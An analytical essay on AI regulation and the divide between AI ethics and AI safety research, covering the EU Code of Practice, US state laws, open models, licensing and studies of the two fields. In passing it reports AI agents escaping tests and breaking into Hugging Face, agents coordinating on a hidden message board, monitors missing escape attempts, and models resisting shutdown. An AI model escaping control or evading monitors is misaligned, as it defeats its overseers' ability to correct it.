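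The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and both break-ins happened during internal tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption protects the companies, the law will have a serious gap, since an agent can escape from a laboratory months before its maker sells it.

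### How discrimination became optional in the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't list the systemic risks that a company must assess. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, specifies them, and its drafters had to decide whether to include discrimination.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice at first counted large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed it with five others: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, and mass manipulation. The draft also included bias among a model's dangerous tendencies, alongside deception and power-seeking. Yoshua Bengio, one of the code's chairs, later led the International AI Safety Report that dropped bias.

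The second draft, in December 2024, divided the risks into two tiers, and the lower one included fundamental rights in general. The third, in March 2025, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that companies could choose whether to assess. According to CDT, the drafters considered such risks serious but thought that other laws, including the Act's own rules for high-risk systems, dealt with them better.

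They also argued from the text of the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Helping someone design a pathogen may require such capabilities, but discrimination can result from using something as simple as a spreadsheet.

CDT replied that the Act's introductory notes list harmful bias and discrimination as examples, and that a model's risk grows with its reach as well as its abilities. If thousands of employers build their hiring tools on one model, its biases affect all of them. CDT also cited evidence that larger models were better at understanding African American English but more prejudiced against it, so greater ability can make discrimination worse.

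Civil society groups told the Commission in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that the Code must not abandon fundamental rights and the protection of children. The Act's lead negotiators also objected, arguing in a letter cited in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* that large-scale adoption of a model can be enough to create risks to fundamental rights and children.

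They did not get discrimination back on the compulsory list. The final Code, dated July 10, 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025), names four risks that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they can still conclude that discrimination isn't specific to their model's advanced capabilities.

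The drafters' reading of the definition is reasonable, but their assurance about other laws looks much weaker now that the Omnibus has postponed the rules they relied on, those for high-risk systems, by 16 months. The same amendments show that legislators can close a gap when they think it is urgent. The groups had also objected that the draft made sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults an optional risk, and the Omnibus banned AI systems for producing such images, starting December 2, 2026.

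### American states

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so separate laws cover the two concerns. The table shows how the main rules would apply to our two examples.

| Rule | Main concern | Small hiring program | Frontier model with no listed use | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination at work | Covered | Not covered | In force |
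| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions about individuals | Covered | Not covered | Applies from January 2027, but the state cannot yet enforce it |
| California's automated-decision rules | Automated decisions about individuals | Covered if it largely replaces human judgement | Not covered | Existing uses must comply by January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Not covered | Covered | In force |
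| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Not covered | Covered | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Control of powerful AI | Not covered | Covered if its maker signed | Voluntary, with a first deadline of December 31 |

Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required companies to assess their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the state repealed it in May 2026 and dropped both duties.

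Under the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer must tell applicants that it uses such software. If the software contributes to a rejection, the employer must explain the software's role within 30 days. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a review by a trained person who can overrule the decision, but the employer only has to offer the review if it is "commercially reasonable". Under the final rules, an employer that refuses a review on this ground needs specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

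Individual review is a poor way to find discrimination. If a program unfairly rejects an extra 2% of Black applicants, 20 people in every 1,000 are affected, and none of them can tell from their own rejection that it was unfair. Someone has to compare the groups, which the 2024 law would have made companies do. Colorado's older discrimination law still applies, and the new law confirms that victims can use it against both the employer and the software's developer.

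The new law also exempts general-purpose chatbots that nobody intends to use for important decisions and whose terms forbid such use. An employer who asks one to rank applicants probably loses the exemption, because the employer intends that use, but the chatbot's maker would usually have no obligations under the law.

California and New York have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which AI Law Tracker lists as taking effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires companies to report incidents faster.

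A biased hiring program could cost its victims more than $1 billion in lost wages without counting as a catastrophe under SB 53, because the law's definition covers only single incidents of particular kinds. But California has separate rules for automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) notes that companies already using AI for such decisions must comply by January 1, 2027. California has therefore ended up protecting against both dangers, as the EU set out to do.

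### Federal action

The federal government has mostly worked against state rules on discrimination. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and his order singled out Colorado's. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, the department asked to join the case, arguing that the state's 2024 law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

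The argument has some force, because a company that has to equalise results between groups may be tempted to hold them to different standards. But it can often find a better measure, as the maker of the hospital software did when it agreed to stop treating costs as a measure of illness. Colorado has since dropped the duty, but a court order still stops the state from enforcing the replacement. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask for an injunction. The state may not act on any violation that happens before the court's ruling or within 14 days after it, so companies could break the law in January without ever facing a state penalty.

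The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warns that the administration is also trying to end liability for unjustified unequal outcomes in general. Victims would then have to prove that a company discriminated on purpose, which is nearly impossible with software. Companies would also be better off not knowing how their systems behave.

The administration does regulate one kind of bias. Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and treats diversity, equity and inclusion as the main threat to both. The order gives rejected job applicants no rights. It also doesn't address loss of control, since a neutral model could still break out of a test.

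The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, comes closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards are set. The commitments are voluntary, and none of these deadlines concerns discrimination.

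### Open models

The two concerns conflict most clearly over open models, whose parameters anyone can download. AI safety researchers often want companies to keep the most capable models on their own servers, where the companies can watch for misuse, fix flaws and withdraw a model. A company can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and users can train the safeguards out of them. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models will be too dangerous to publish.

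AI ethics researchers have good reasons to want access to model weights. Karvonen and Marks could edit out a model's racial bias without its maker's permission because they had access to its internals. A public agency with its own copy of a model can keep the version that made a disputed decision, whereas a vendor might replace a hosted model overnight. Open models also weaken the hold of a few companies over everyone else, which matters to anyone who fears rule by a small group.

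AI safety researchers reply that an auditor can get this access without publication. A company could let approved researchers examine a model on its own servers, or release it in stages. But if the company approves the researchers, it is unlikely to choose its harshest critics. A law could give that decision to a regulator.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues shifted the argument to how much danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines and closed models. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured this. It is the right comparison, but the added danger changes as models improve. A regulator who waits for proof that a published model is dangerous will be too late to withdraw it.

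Most of the open models that discrimination researchers use are far below any plausible danger threshold. Karvonen and Marks's four downloadable models could all remain public under a rule that restricted only models with proven dangerous abilities. The conflict arises with the few most capable models, if employers and agencies use them to make decisions about people. The makers of those models would need to give independent auditors access to the internals as a condition of withholding them from everyone else.

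### Licences and the concentration of power

Under a licensing system, a company would need permission before training or releasing a very capable model. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. Licensing appeals to people who fear an AI takeover because there might be no one left to enforce a fine afterwards. The AI Act does not require companies to get approval first, though the Commission can demand changes to a model or restrict its sale.

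Critics fear that licences would protect the companies that already have them. Marc Andreessen has warned of a government-approved cartel, and Gebru has complained of regulatory capture. Supporters answer that a high threshold would exempt almost every small company, and that competition among more laboratories could make all of them less careful.

That answers the worry about small companies but not the worry about power. A government that decides who may build the most powerful AI could demand favours in return, such as help with surveillance. Published criteria, an independent agency and a right to appeal to the courts would reduce this danger but not remove it. Someone who fears rule by a few people more than a technical accident could still reasonably oppose licences altogether.

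The idea is less foreign to AI ethics than the dispute suggests, since *Nature*'s editors also wanted companies to test AI before release. But a licence for hiring software would raise the same concern about competition. Exempting small companies would be a worse solution here than for AI laboratories, because a ten-person vendor's software can reject as many applicants as a large vendor's, while a small laboratory is unlikely to train the most dangerous model. The Omnibus nevertheless gives simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees, if their finances are also below set limits.

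### Too few regulators

Enforcing both kinds of law draws on the same limited supply of officials who understand AI. Colorado's legislature gave its law department $46,190 for the new law's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee, or about 830 hours a year. If each investigation took 40 hours, that would be enough for about 20. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). That focus is understandable given how little time the office has, but companies seldom intend the faults in their software.

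Someone who puts disempowerment first might say that scarce experts should go where a mistake would be irreversible. Someone who puts discrimination first could answer that regulators learn from cases that actually occur, and that an office with no experience of enforcement won't be ready for a catastrophe. Both sides would gain if companies paid for enforcement. Orrick notes that the AI Office can now recover its costs from a company that it finds in breach, but the office must first pay for the investigation. A yearly fee on every company covered by a law would provide the money in advance.

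### Duties that serve both concerns

Some duties, such as incident reporting, help with both harms, although lawmakers can easily draft them too narrowly. CDT points out that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the same duty can cover a discriminatory system and an escaped agent. The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the supervisor of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a laboratory sold a hiring tool based on its model, the same office would receive reports about both the tool and the model.

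California's SB 53 is much narrower. It leaves out discrimination, and it counts a loss of control as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it wouldn't have met that definition. A separate clause about models that deceive their developers might have covered it, but a law meant to prevent catastrophes should clearly require reports of near misses. For discrimination, incident reports are less useful without regular testing, because a company can't report a pattern it hasn't looked for.

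Outside audits have a similar problem of scope. The third draft of the EU's Code required independent assessors for the most powerful models, which CDT welcomed. But the assessors only had to examine the risks the company had chosen, and they didn't have to report any it had left out. The Leadership Conference wants mandatory independent audits for unequal outcomes in hiring, housing, credit and other fields. The two kinds of audit need different tests, but in both the auditor needs a legal right to access the system and publish the findings, and legal protection from being dismissed by the company for bad news.

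Whistleblower protection matters because employees are often the first to learn of a problem, as the OpenAI team was when it noticed the agents' message board. California already protected workers who report illegal conduct, which includes most discrimination. But taking a small risk of catastrophe is often legal, so SB 53 added protection for employees of frontier developers who report a serious danger to the public.

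Liability law could address both discrimination and disempowerment without requiring officials to foresee each harm. Colorado's new law divides liability for discrimination between developer and employer according to fault, and it voids contracts that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other. A similar rule would suit harm caused by an AI agent, since its developer, the company that deployed it and the person who instructed it may all have contributed.

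However, lawsuits deter both harms too weakly. Victims of biased software often lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer, or never find out that they were harmed. Class actions and public enforcement can help. After a catastrophe, the damage could exceed everything the company owns, or there might be no courts left to hear the case. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should charge companies for such risks in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one was possible. Suppose an accident had a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, and the company could have paid only $1 trillion. The extra damages would be 1% of the $9 trillion it could not have paid, or $90 billion. A court would have to estimate that 1%, and forecasters' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

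## How separate the two research fields are, and proposals for joining them

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly work with different colleagues and publish in different places, so few understand both discrimination and dangerous behaviour in AI models. A regulator that wants to test one model for both needs staff who do. Two recent studies tried to measure how separate the fields are, and both found a real gap, though some of their headline figures exaggerate it.

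### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who co-writes papers. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms from AI safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 from AI ethics, such as "racial bias". A language model then discarded matching papers that were about something else, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

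Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as safety if it matched only safety terms, as ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and as mixed otherwise (9.5% of papers). They classified authors in the same way and linked any two who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1% joined two authors in the same field. The share would have been about half if field had made no difference to who worked together.

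The published figure of 83.1% of links staying within a field does not seem to count mixed authors as a separate group. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had used terms from both lists and so counted as mixed. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% stay within safety, and the equivalent for ethics is 68.2%. So for every 100 links between two safety researchers, there are about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between the fields. That puts 177 of 213 links within a field, which matches the published 83.1% without any separate links for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either dropped the mixed authors from this calculation or assigned each of them to a side.

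However, shared vocabulary is only weak evidence of shared interests. The safety list includes "explainability", although many people who study it want to help people challenge refused loans. A different list could have moved many authors from one group to another.

Roytburg and Miller also tested how much the connections between the fields depend on the authors with the most collaborators. When they removed the top 400, the share of links that cross between the fields fell from 16.9% to 9.3%, so a fairly small number of prolific people do much of the joint work.

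Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found the best-connected 5% of authors on 88.1% of the chains. (The abstract says 5% of papers, but the result concerns authors.) The 88.1% figure is weak evidence of a divide, because it was still 86.4% when they shuffled the field labels at random. In almost any subject, a few scientists have a great many co-authors, and most chains will run through them whether or not there is a divide.

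When Roytburg and Miller removed 100 authors, the share of chains running through the top 1% fell from 58% to zero, which the published version presents as a sign of extreme fragility. The share also fell to zero with shuffled labels. The top 1% is only about 46 people, so the 100 removed probably included all of them.

The two fields are also not very far apart in the network. A chain of five steps or fewer connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the field labels were assigned at random. The share is slightly lower, at 15.0%, for pairs of two ethics researchers.

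All these figures come from conference papers, but AI safety researchers publish a lot of their work as preprints and blog posts. Co-authorship also doesn't measure how much researchers read work from the other field, and someone may learn a great deal from that work without writing a paper with anyone in the field.

### Who discusses whose ideas

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. They collected 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES, the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 AI safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions. The integration score measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Each paper falls into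 one of four modes, depending on whether each score is high (3 or 4) or low (1 or 2).

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% (26) | 0.3% (6) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% (24) | 2.7% (48) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% (21) | 2.1% (38) |

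Disengaged work leaves out the other field's concerns, as when a paper on fair credit scoring never mentions loss of control. Radical confrontation attacks the other field's whole way of seeing the problem. In compartmentalised coexistence, both sets of concerns appear but nobody discusses where they conflict, as when a conference holds separate sessions on fairness and alignment. In critical bridging, researchers state the disagreements openly and still develop a shared problem, method or policy.

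Overall, 95.4% of the papers were classed as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score can't show that anyone refused. An engineer writing about a robot arm that fails in unfamiliar lighting has no reason to mention racial bias in hiring. Most papers in any specialised field don't discuss neighbouring fields, and the study has no comparison, such as how often labour economists discuss banking, to show whether 95.4% is unusual.

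AI ethics papers were more than four times as likely as AI safety papers to be confrontational, while AI safety papers were nearly twice as likely to do critical bridging. The difference in bridging arose because AI safety papers mentioned the other field more often, in 40% of papers compared with 25%. Among papers that mentioned the other field, about 5% in each field did critical bridging.

The difference in confrontation doesn't disappear in the same way. Among AI ethics papers that mention AI safety, 5.5% are confrontational, compared with 0.9% of AI safety papers that mention AI ethics. One possible reason is that AI ethics researchers believe AI safety takes money and attention from their field, whereas AI safety researchers have less to complain about.

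These classifications depend heavily on the language model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. At first it was fairly low, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons for the scores they disagreed with, and changed their own where they found the reasons convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but it also meant the human scores were no longer independent of the model's.

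The check also covered only 100 of the roughly 3,400 papers that the model had first classified as disengaged. If even 1% of those were misclassified, the model missed about 34 papers, more than half as many as the 59 it counted as critical bridging. An error of that size might change the exact counts but not the broad picture.

The papers that engage with the other field discuss what AI should do much more than how to engineer it. About 31% of critical bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged ones. A typical example uses a safety technique to examine whose values a model should have. None of the 59 critical bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, while 20% of disengaged papers do.

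### Five problems to share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then used another model to code the arguments in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, this time without an independent human check. They propose five problems the two fields could work on together.

The most common theme in these papers was what a test of an AI system can prove. An AI ethics researcher may complain that a benchmark has no clear definition of what it measures, while an AI safety researcher finds that a supposed lie detector for models is detecting the word "not". Both are complaining that a test may not measure what it is supposed to, so a joint account of what makes a test valid seems the easiest first step toward joining the two fields.

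They also want researchers to map how safeguards against one harm cause another, as toxicity filters did when they removed African American English. Another problem is how to reconcile security with access to open models. Both sides have often stated their positions on this, but few people have worked on technical answers.

The most neglected of the five is the safety of many AI systems acting together, which only six of the papers discuss. It is a good subject for joint work because the same mathematics applies to both concerns. Suppose three employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the programs make independent mistakes, a qualified person who applies to all three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly rejected by all of them. If the programs run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 1 in 10. Similarly, if a laboratory uses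 three monitors to watch an AI agent and each misses 10% of escape attempts, the chance that all three miss an attempt is 1 in 1,000 if they fail independently and 1 in 10 if they miss the same attempts.

The remaining problem is how to give the public real oversight of companies that are racing each other. Public oversight comes up in 13 of the 38 critical bridging papers from AI safety but in only 1 of the 21 from AI ethics. AI ethics researchers do care about the subject, and they discuss it in 7 of their 26 confrontational papers, but they tend to raise it when arguing with the other field.

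### Agreeing on words or on a single rule

Proposals for reconciling the two fields are older than the public quarrel of 2023, and some ask for much more agreement than others.

Prunkl and Whittlestone ask only for clearer language. They would replace "near-term" and "long-term" with four separate questions, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. This scheme accommodates research that the old labels obscured, such as work on how today's algorithms might entrench inequality for generations. Researchers could adopt it without changing any of their views, so it can clear up misunderstandings but can't settle how funding should be divided.

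In a 2023 article on the battle between short-term and long-term AI risks, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argue that people should keep the assessment of a particular risk separate from the politics of risk. For example, whether an AI agent could escape from a laboratory is a separate question from whether the laboratory gains from public fear. They accept that disputes over probabilities will continue, but warn that the quarrel could leave both kinds of risk uncontrolled. Their rule is sound, but it is hard to follow when the people assessing a risk also have a stake in the answer.

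Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two sides agree on particular policies without agreeing on the reasons. They take this idea from constitutional law, where the American scholar Cass Sunstein called it an incompletely theorised agreement. Judges with opposed philosophies, for example, can often agree on who should win a case. A well-known example outside the courts is the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

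Suppose Maria, who studies discrimination, and Tom, who fears an AI takeover, both support a law that requires outside audits of AI systems. Maria wants auditors to catch hiring programs that unfairly reject women, while Tom wants them to catch models that hide dangerous abilities. They never need to discuss which concern matters more. With a budget of €10 million a year, the auditing agency checks 60 hiring and benefits programs at €100,000 each and four of the most powerful models at €1 million each.

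Then the government cuts the budget to €6 million. Maria would keep all 60 program audits and drop the model tests. Tom would keep the four model tests and only 20 of the program audits. They could compromise on 40 program audits and two model tests. But to defend that split against any other, they would have to say how many unfairly rejected applicants matter as much as a given reduction in the risk of a takeover, a question they had been able to avoid before the cut.

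The agreement was still worth making, because it gave them an agency that each might have failed to win alone, for as long as the money lasted. They could also have prepared for the cut by agreeing early how to share any loss, before either knew who would gain from reopening the question. Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements are brittle, work best as a stopgap and may remain vague.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also separates the two concerns. Its drafters kept loss of control on the list of risks that companies must assess, but made assessing discrimination optional.

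### Agreeing on facts, purposes and methods

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that it is a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected, and that researchers who focus on one have good reasons to take the other seriously. The strength of their argument depends on how close the connections are. The connection is close where discrimination and loss of human control both come from developers' poor control over their models. The idea that discrimination itself leads to a loss of human control has much weaker support, so a researcher could accept some of the connections and still ignore most of the other field's work.

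Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two sides presentists and futurists. He thinks the division between them matters less than the one between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. He asks presentists and futurists to agree that AI should benefit society, so that they could work together to change the norms of computer science, do technical research that makes any AI system more beneficial, and bring people who understand AI into government.

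Baum also sees an irony in the dispute. Opposition to racial bias rests on the principle that everyone counts equally. Futurists apply the same principle to people not yet born, and some conclude that today's racial bias deserves little of their attention.

His division fits 2018 better than 2026. Resistance to both fields now comes often from companies with competitors and investors, and seldom from scholars who love intelligence for its own sake. Nearly every AI company says it wants to benefit society, so the societalist principle excludes hardly anyone.

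Baum predicted that people concerned about the social effects of current AI would turn their attention to advanced AI as it came closer, because it would then be current. The break-ins of July 2026 are a partial test of this prediction, since they were a good occasion for such a change. Gebru still rejects talk of superintelligence, so people evidently don't shift their attention automatically when the technology changes.

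In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued for sociotechnical safety, an approach that would require the two fields to agree on method. Under this approach, a system's safety depends on the people and institutions around it as well as on the model, and technologists should not decide alone which risks count. The approach suits both concerns, since poor organisation and software both contributed to the wrongful arrests in Jacksonville and to the attack on Hugging Face.

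Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left sociotechnical safety out of their study because they found its practical meaning unclear. They suspect that the call for a social approach explains some of the compartmentalised coexistence in AI safety papers, because writers may have answered it without really taking up ideas from AI ethics.

### Why agreement doesn't produce joint work

The most ambitious attempt to bring the communities together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which holds an annual conference. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 to learn why so few in either field observe or question people to study how AI affects them. They found most of these researchers through the association.

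The participants rated four possible harms from AI. Researchers with technical, social and governance backgrounds agreed closely on how great the risks were, and rated biased decisions and human extinction above the other two. Much of the dispute over priorities would disappear if every researcher thought this way, but people who go to a conference on safe and ethical AI are more likely than most to take both harms seriously.

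The participants had trouble working together anyway. Technical researchers collaborated outside their own discipline less than any other group, and they valued studies with human participants less than social researchers did. Money is part of the reason. One participant lost a grant and had to abandon a roughly $300,000 study of how people work with AI. Another said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000.

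Status also affects which research people take on. A woman who works on theory told Bo and colleagues that she avoided studies with human participants so that her peers would not assume she was doing them because she was a woman. A doctoral student described slipping social questions into a thesis that still had to look like ordinary AI research to a supervisor.

Some participants were disappointed with the conference. One said that the safety groups "have money and presence" there, and another said that the attempt at bridging "didn't quite work this year". Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study at the association's second conference, point out that even its call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

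They would like organisers to require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and to have mixed panels review them. This could work, but some researchers may meet the requirement by adding a co-author who contributed little. Bo and colleagues warn of a similar practice they call "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human participants to make a technical study look more valid than it is.

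Roytburg and Miller also propose shared benchmarks, on which a model would have to both treat social groups equally and resist attempts to bypass its safeguards. If the benchmark averaged the two results, a model scoring 98% on security and 60% on fairness would rank just above one scoring 78% on both. Requiring a minimum score on each would prevent that, but somebody would have to choose the minimums.

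### The case against joining the fields

AI ethics researchers have the most to lose from a merger, because AI safety has far more money. The main AI safety funders could pay for a joint field, and researchers tend to do work that funders understand. Bo and colleagues warn that unifying the fields from above could cause "epistemic collapse", in which a single way of finding things out replaces many. A shared project can also drop one field's concerns, and a small example is the International AI Safety Report, which dropped bias in 2026.

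Joint work may also soften criticism of AI companies. Many AI safety researchers work for the companies that AI ethics researchers want to hold to account, or depend on them for access to unreleased models. A researcher who hopes to renew a joint project with one of these companies has a reason to phrase the results gently.

Confrontation can also be useful. One of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples of confrontation is the paper by Raji and colleagues on AI products that don't work, which is still a good warning to agencies that buy software without evidence that it works. Raji and her colleagues might have made the point less clearly if they had been looking for common ground.

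Separate fields can also catch each other's mistakes. Suppose each field has a 30% chance of overlooking a particular danger. The chance that both overlook it is 9% if they work independently, but could be close to 30% if they read the same papers, use the same tests and train the same students. But separate fields find more only if someone combines their findings, which seldom seems to happen in their papers, given the 95.4% disengagement.

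Most of these objections are to merging communities, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't propose. They want the fields to work on shared problems, and they leave the question of whether people or worldviews can be brought closer to sociologists and anthropologists. They also admit that they set aside cases where the two fields' goals are incompatible, and that confrontation or separation may sometimes be better. A joint project on what makes a test valid poses little threat to either field's independence, but a permanent institution with one budget carries a greater risk that one field will absorb the other.

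### Has any of it worked?

There is very little evidence that any of these proposals has brought the fields closer. Baum, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, Prunkl and Whittlestone, and Stix and Maas had all published theirs by January 2021, and the quarrel became much worse two years later, though it might have been worse still without them.

The best examples of joint work came from practical needs. AI companies adopted model cards, an idea from AI ethics, because they needed a way to report on their products. Karvonen and Marks used interpretability to reduce racial bias in hiring because the tool suited the problem. These cases favour proposals that start from a shared task over those that start from a shared outlook, but they are only a few successes, and an unknown number of similar attempts may have failed.

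Neither of the two large studies can show whether the fields are converging. Roytburg and Miller's collection grew from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, but they report how often authors stayed within their field only as a single figure for the whole period. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise report their four modes for all years together.

Both teams have published their data, so other researchers could calculate the figures year by year. They could also check whether people who attend IASEAI's conferences later write more papers with researchers from the other field than similar people who don't attend. IASEAI held its second conference only in 2026, so many of the papers that began there have yet to appear.

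## Political coalitions that include both sides

Political coalitions have attracted people whom proposals to join the two research fields never reached, because signing a statement takes much less agreement than writing a paper together. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, has organised several of the broadest coalitions. In October 2025 it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among the call's first signatories.

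A union leader worried about jobs could sign that statement alongside someone who feared extinction. It left out every problem that doesn't require superintelligence, not just discrimination, so AI ethics researchers had little reason to feel singled out.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

For its next and more ambitious project, the institute gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026, including union representatives, church leaders, conservative academics and progressive organisers. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that attendees did not know who else was coming until they walked in. The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry because one of them had seen corporate interests take over similar meetings.

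The resulting *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on March 4, contains 33 principles. By the latest count on its website, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed it.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) repeats the October demand on superintelligence almost word for word. It also opposes AI designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It would require an independent review before anyone developed highly autonomous systems that people may be unable to control. Together these clauses would rule out much of the automated AI research that Paul Christiano fears.

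The clauses on concentrated power oppose AI monopolies, government bailouts and exemptions from oversight. They require democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and society, and they bar AI from irreversibly limiting humanity's control over its future. These demands address gradual disempowerment and rule by a few people as well as a sudden takeover.

None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, bias, race or sex. The clause on liberty protects speech, religious practice and association, but not equal treatment.

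Some of the other clauses would still help people whom a system treats unfairly. One would give humans the authority to override AI systems, the power Australia's aged care assessors lost. Others would let people correct wrong data about themselves and find out why a system harmed them and who was responsible.

A job applicant with accurate data would get less help. Developers would be liable for defects, but a vendor could argue that a program that faithfully copies an employer's past decisions is not defective. The "AI Loyalty" principle covers professions with fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put a client's interests first, and an employer owes no such duty to an applicant.

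One signatory, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American labour movement, attached a statement warning against "dangerous, discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and calling for the protection of workers' civil rights.

Signatories only "agree with the spirit" of the Declaration's principles, so it doesn't bind anyone to a particular law. That makes it easier to sign, but it also makes the omission of discrimination harder to excuse, because a general sentence about equal treatment would not have committed anyone to a method of measuring it.

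### Who signed and who stayed away

The April list of signatories accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes AI safety organisations such as ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode, the consumer group Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The best-known signatory from the AI ethics side is Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and co-founder of the AI Now Institute.

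That list did not include Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell, Joy Buolamwini or Inioluwa Deborah Raji. It also did not include AI Now, Gebru's institute DAIR, the ACLU or The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

Some of these organisations knew about the project. The participants listed on the meeting's website (Future of Life Institute, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026) include the head of analytics at the ACLU, whose team works on algorithmic justice, and the director of the AI and human rights programme at EPIC, a privacy organisation. Neither the ACLU nor EPIC was among the signatories in April, and neither appears to have explained why.

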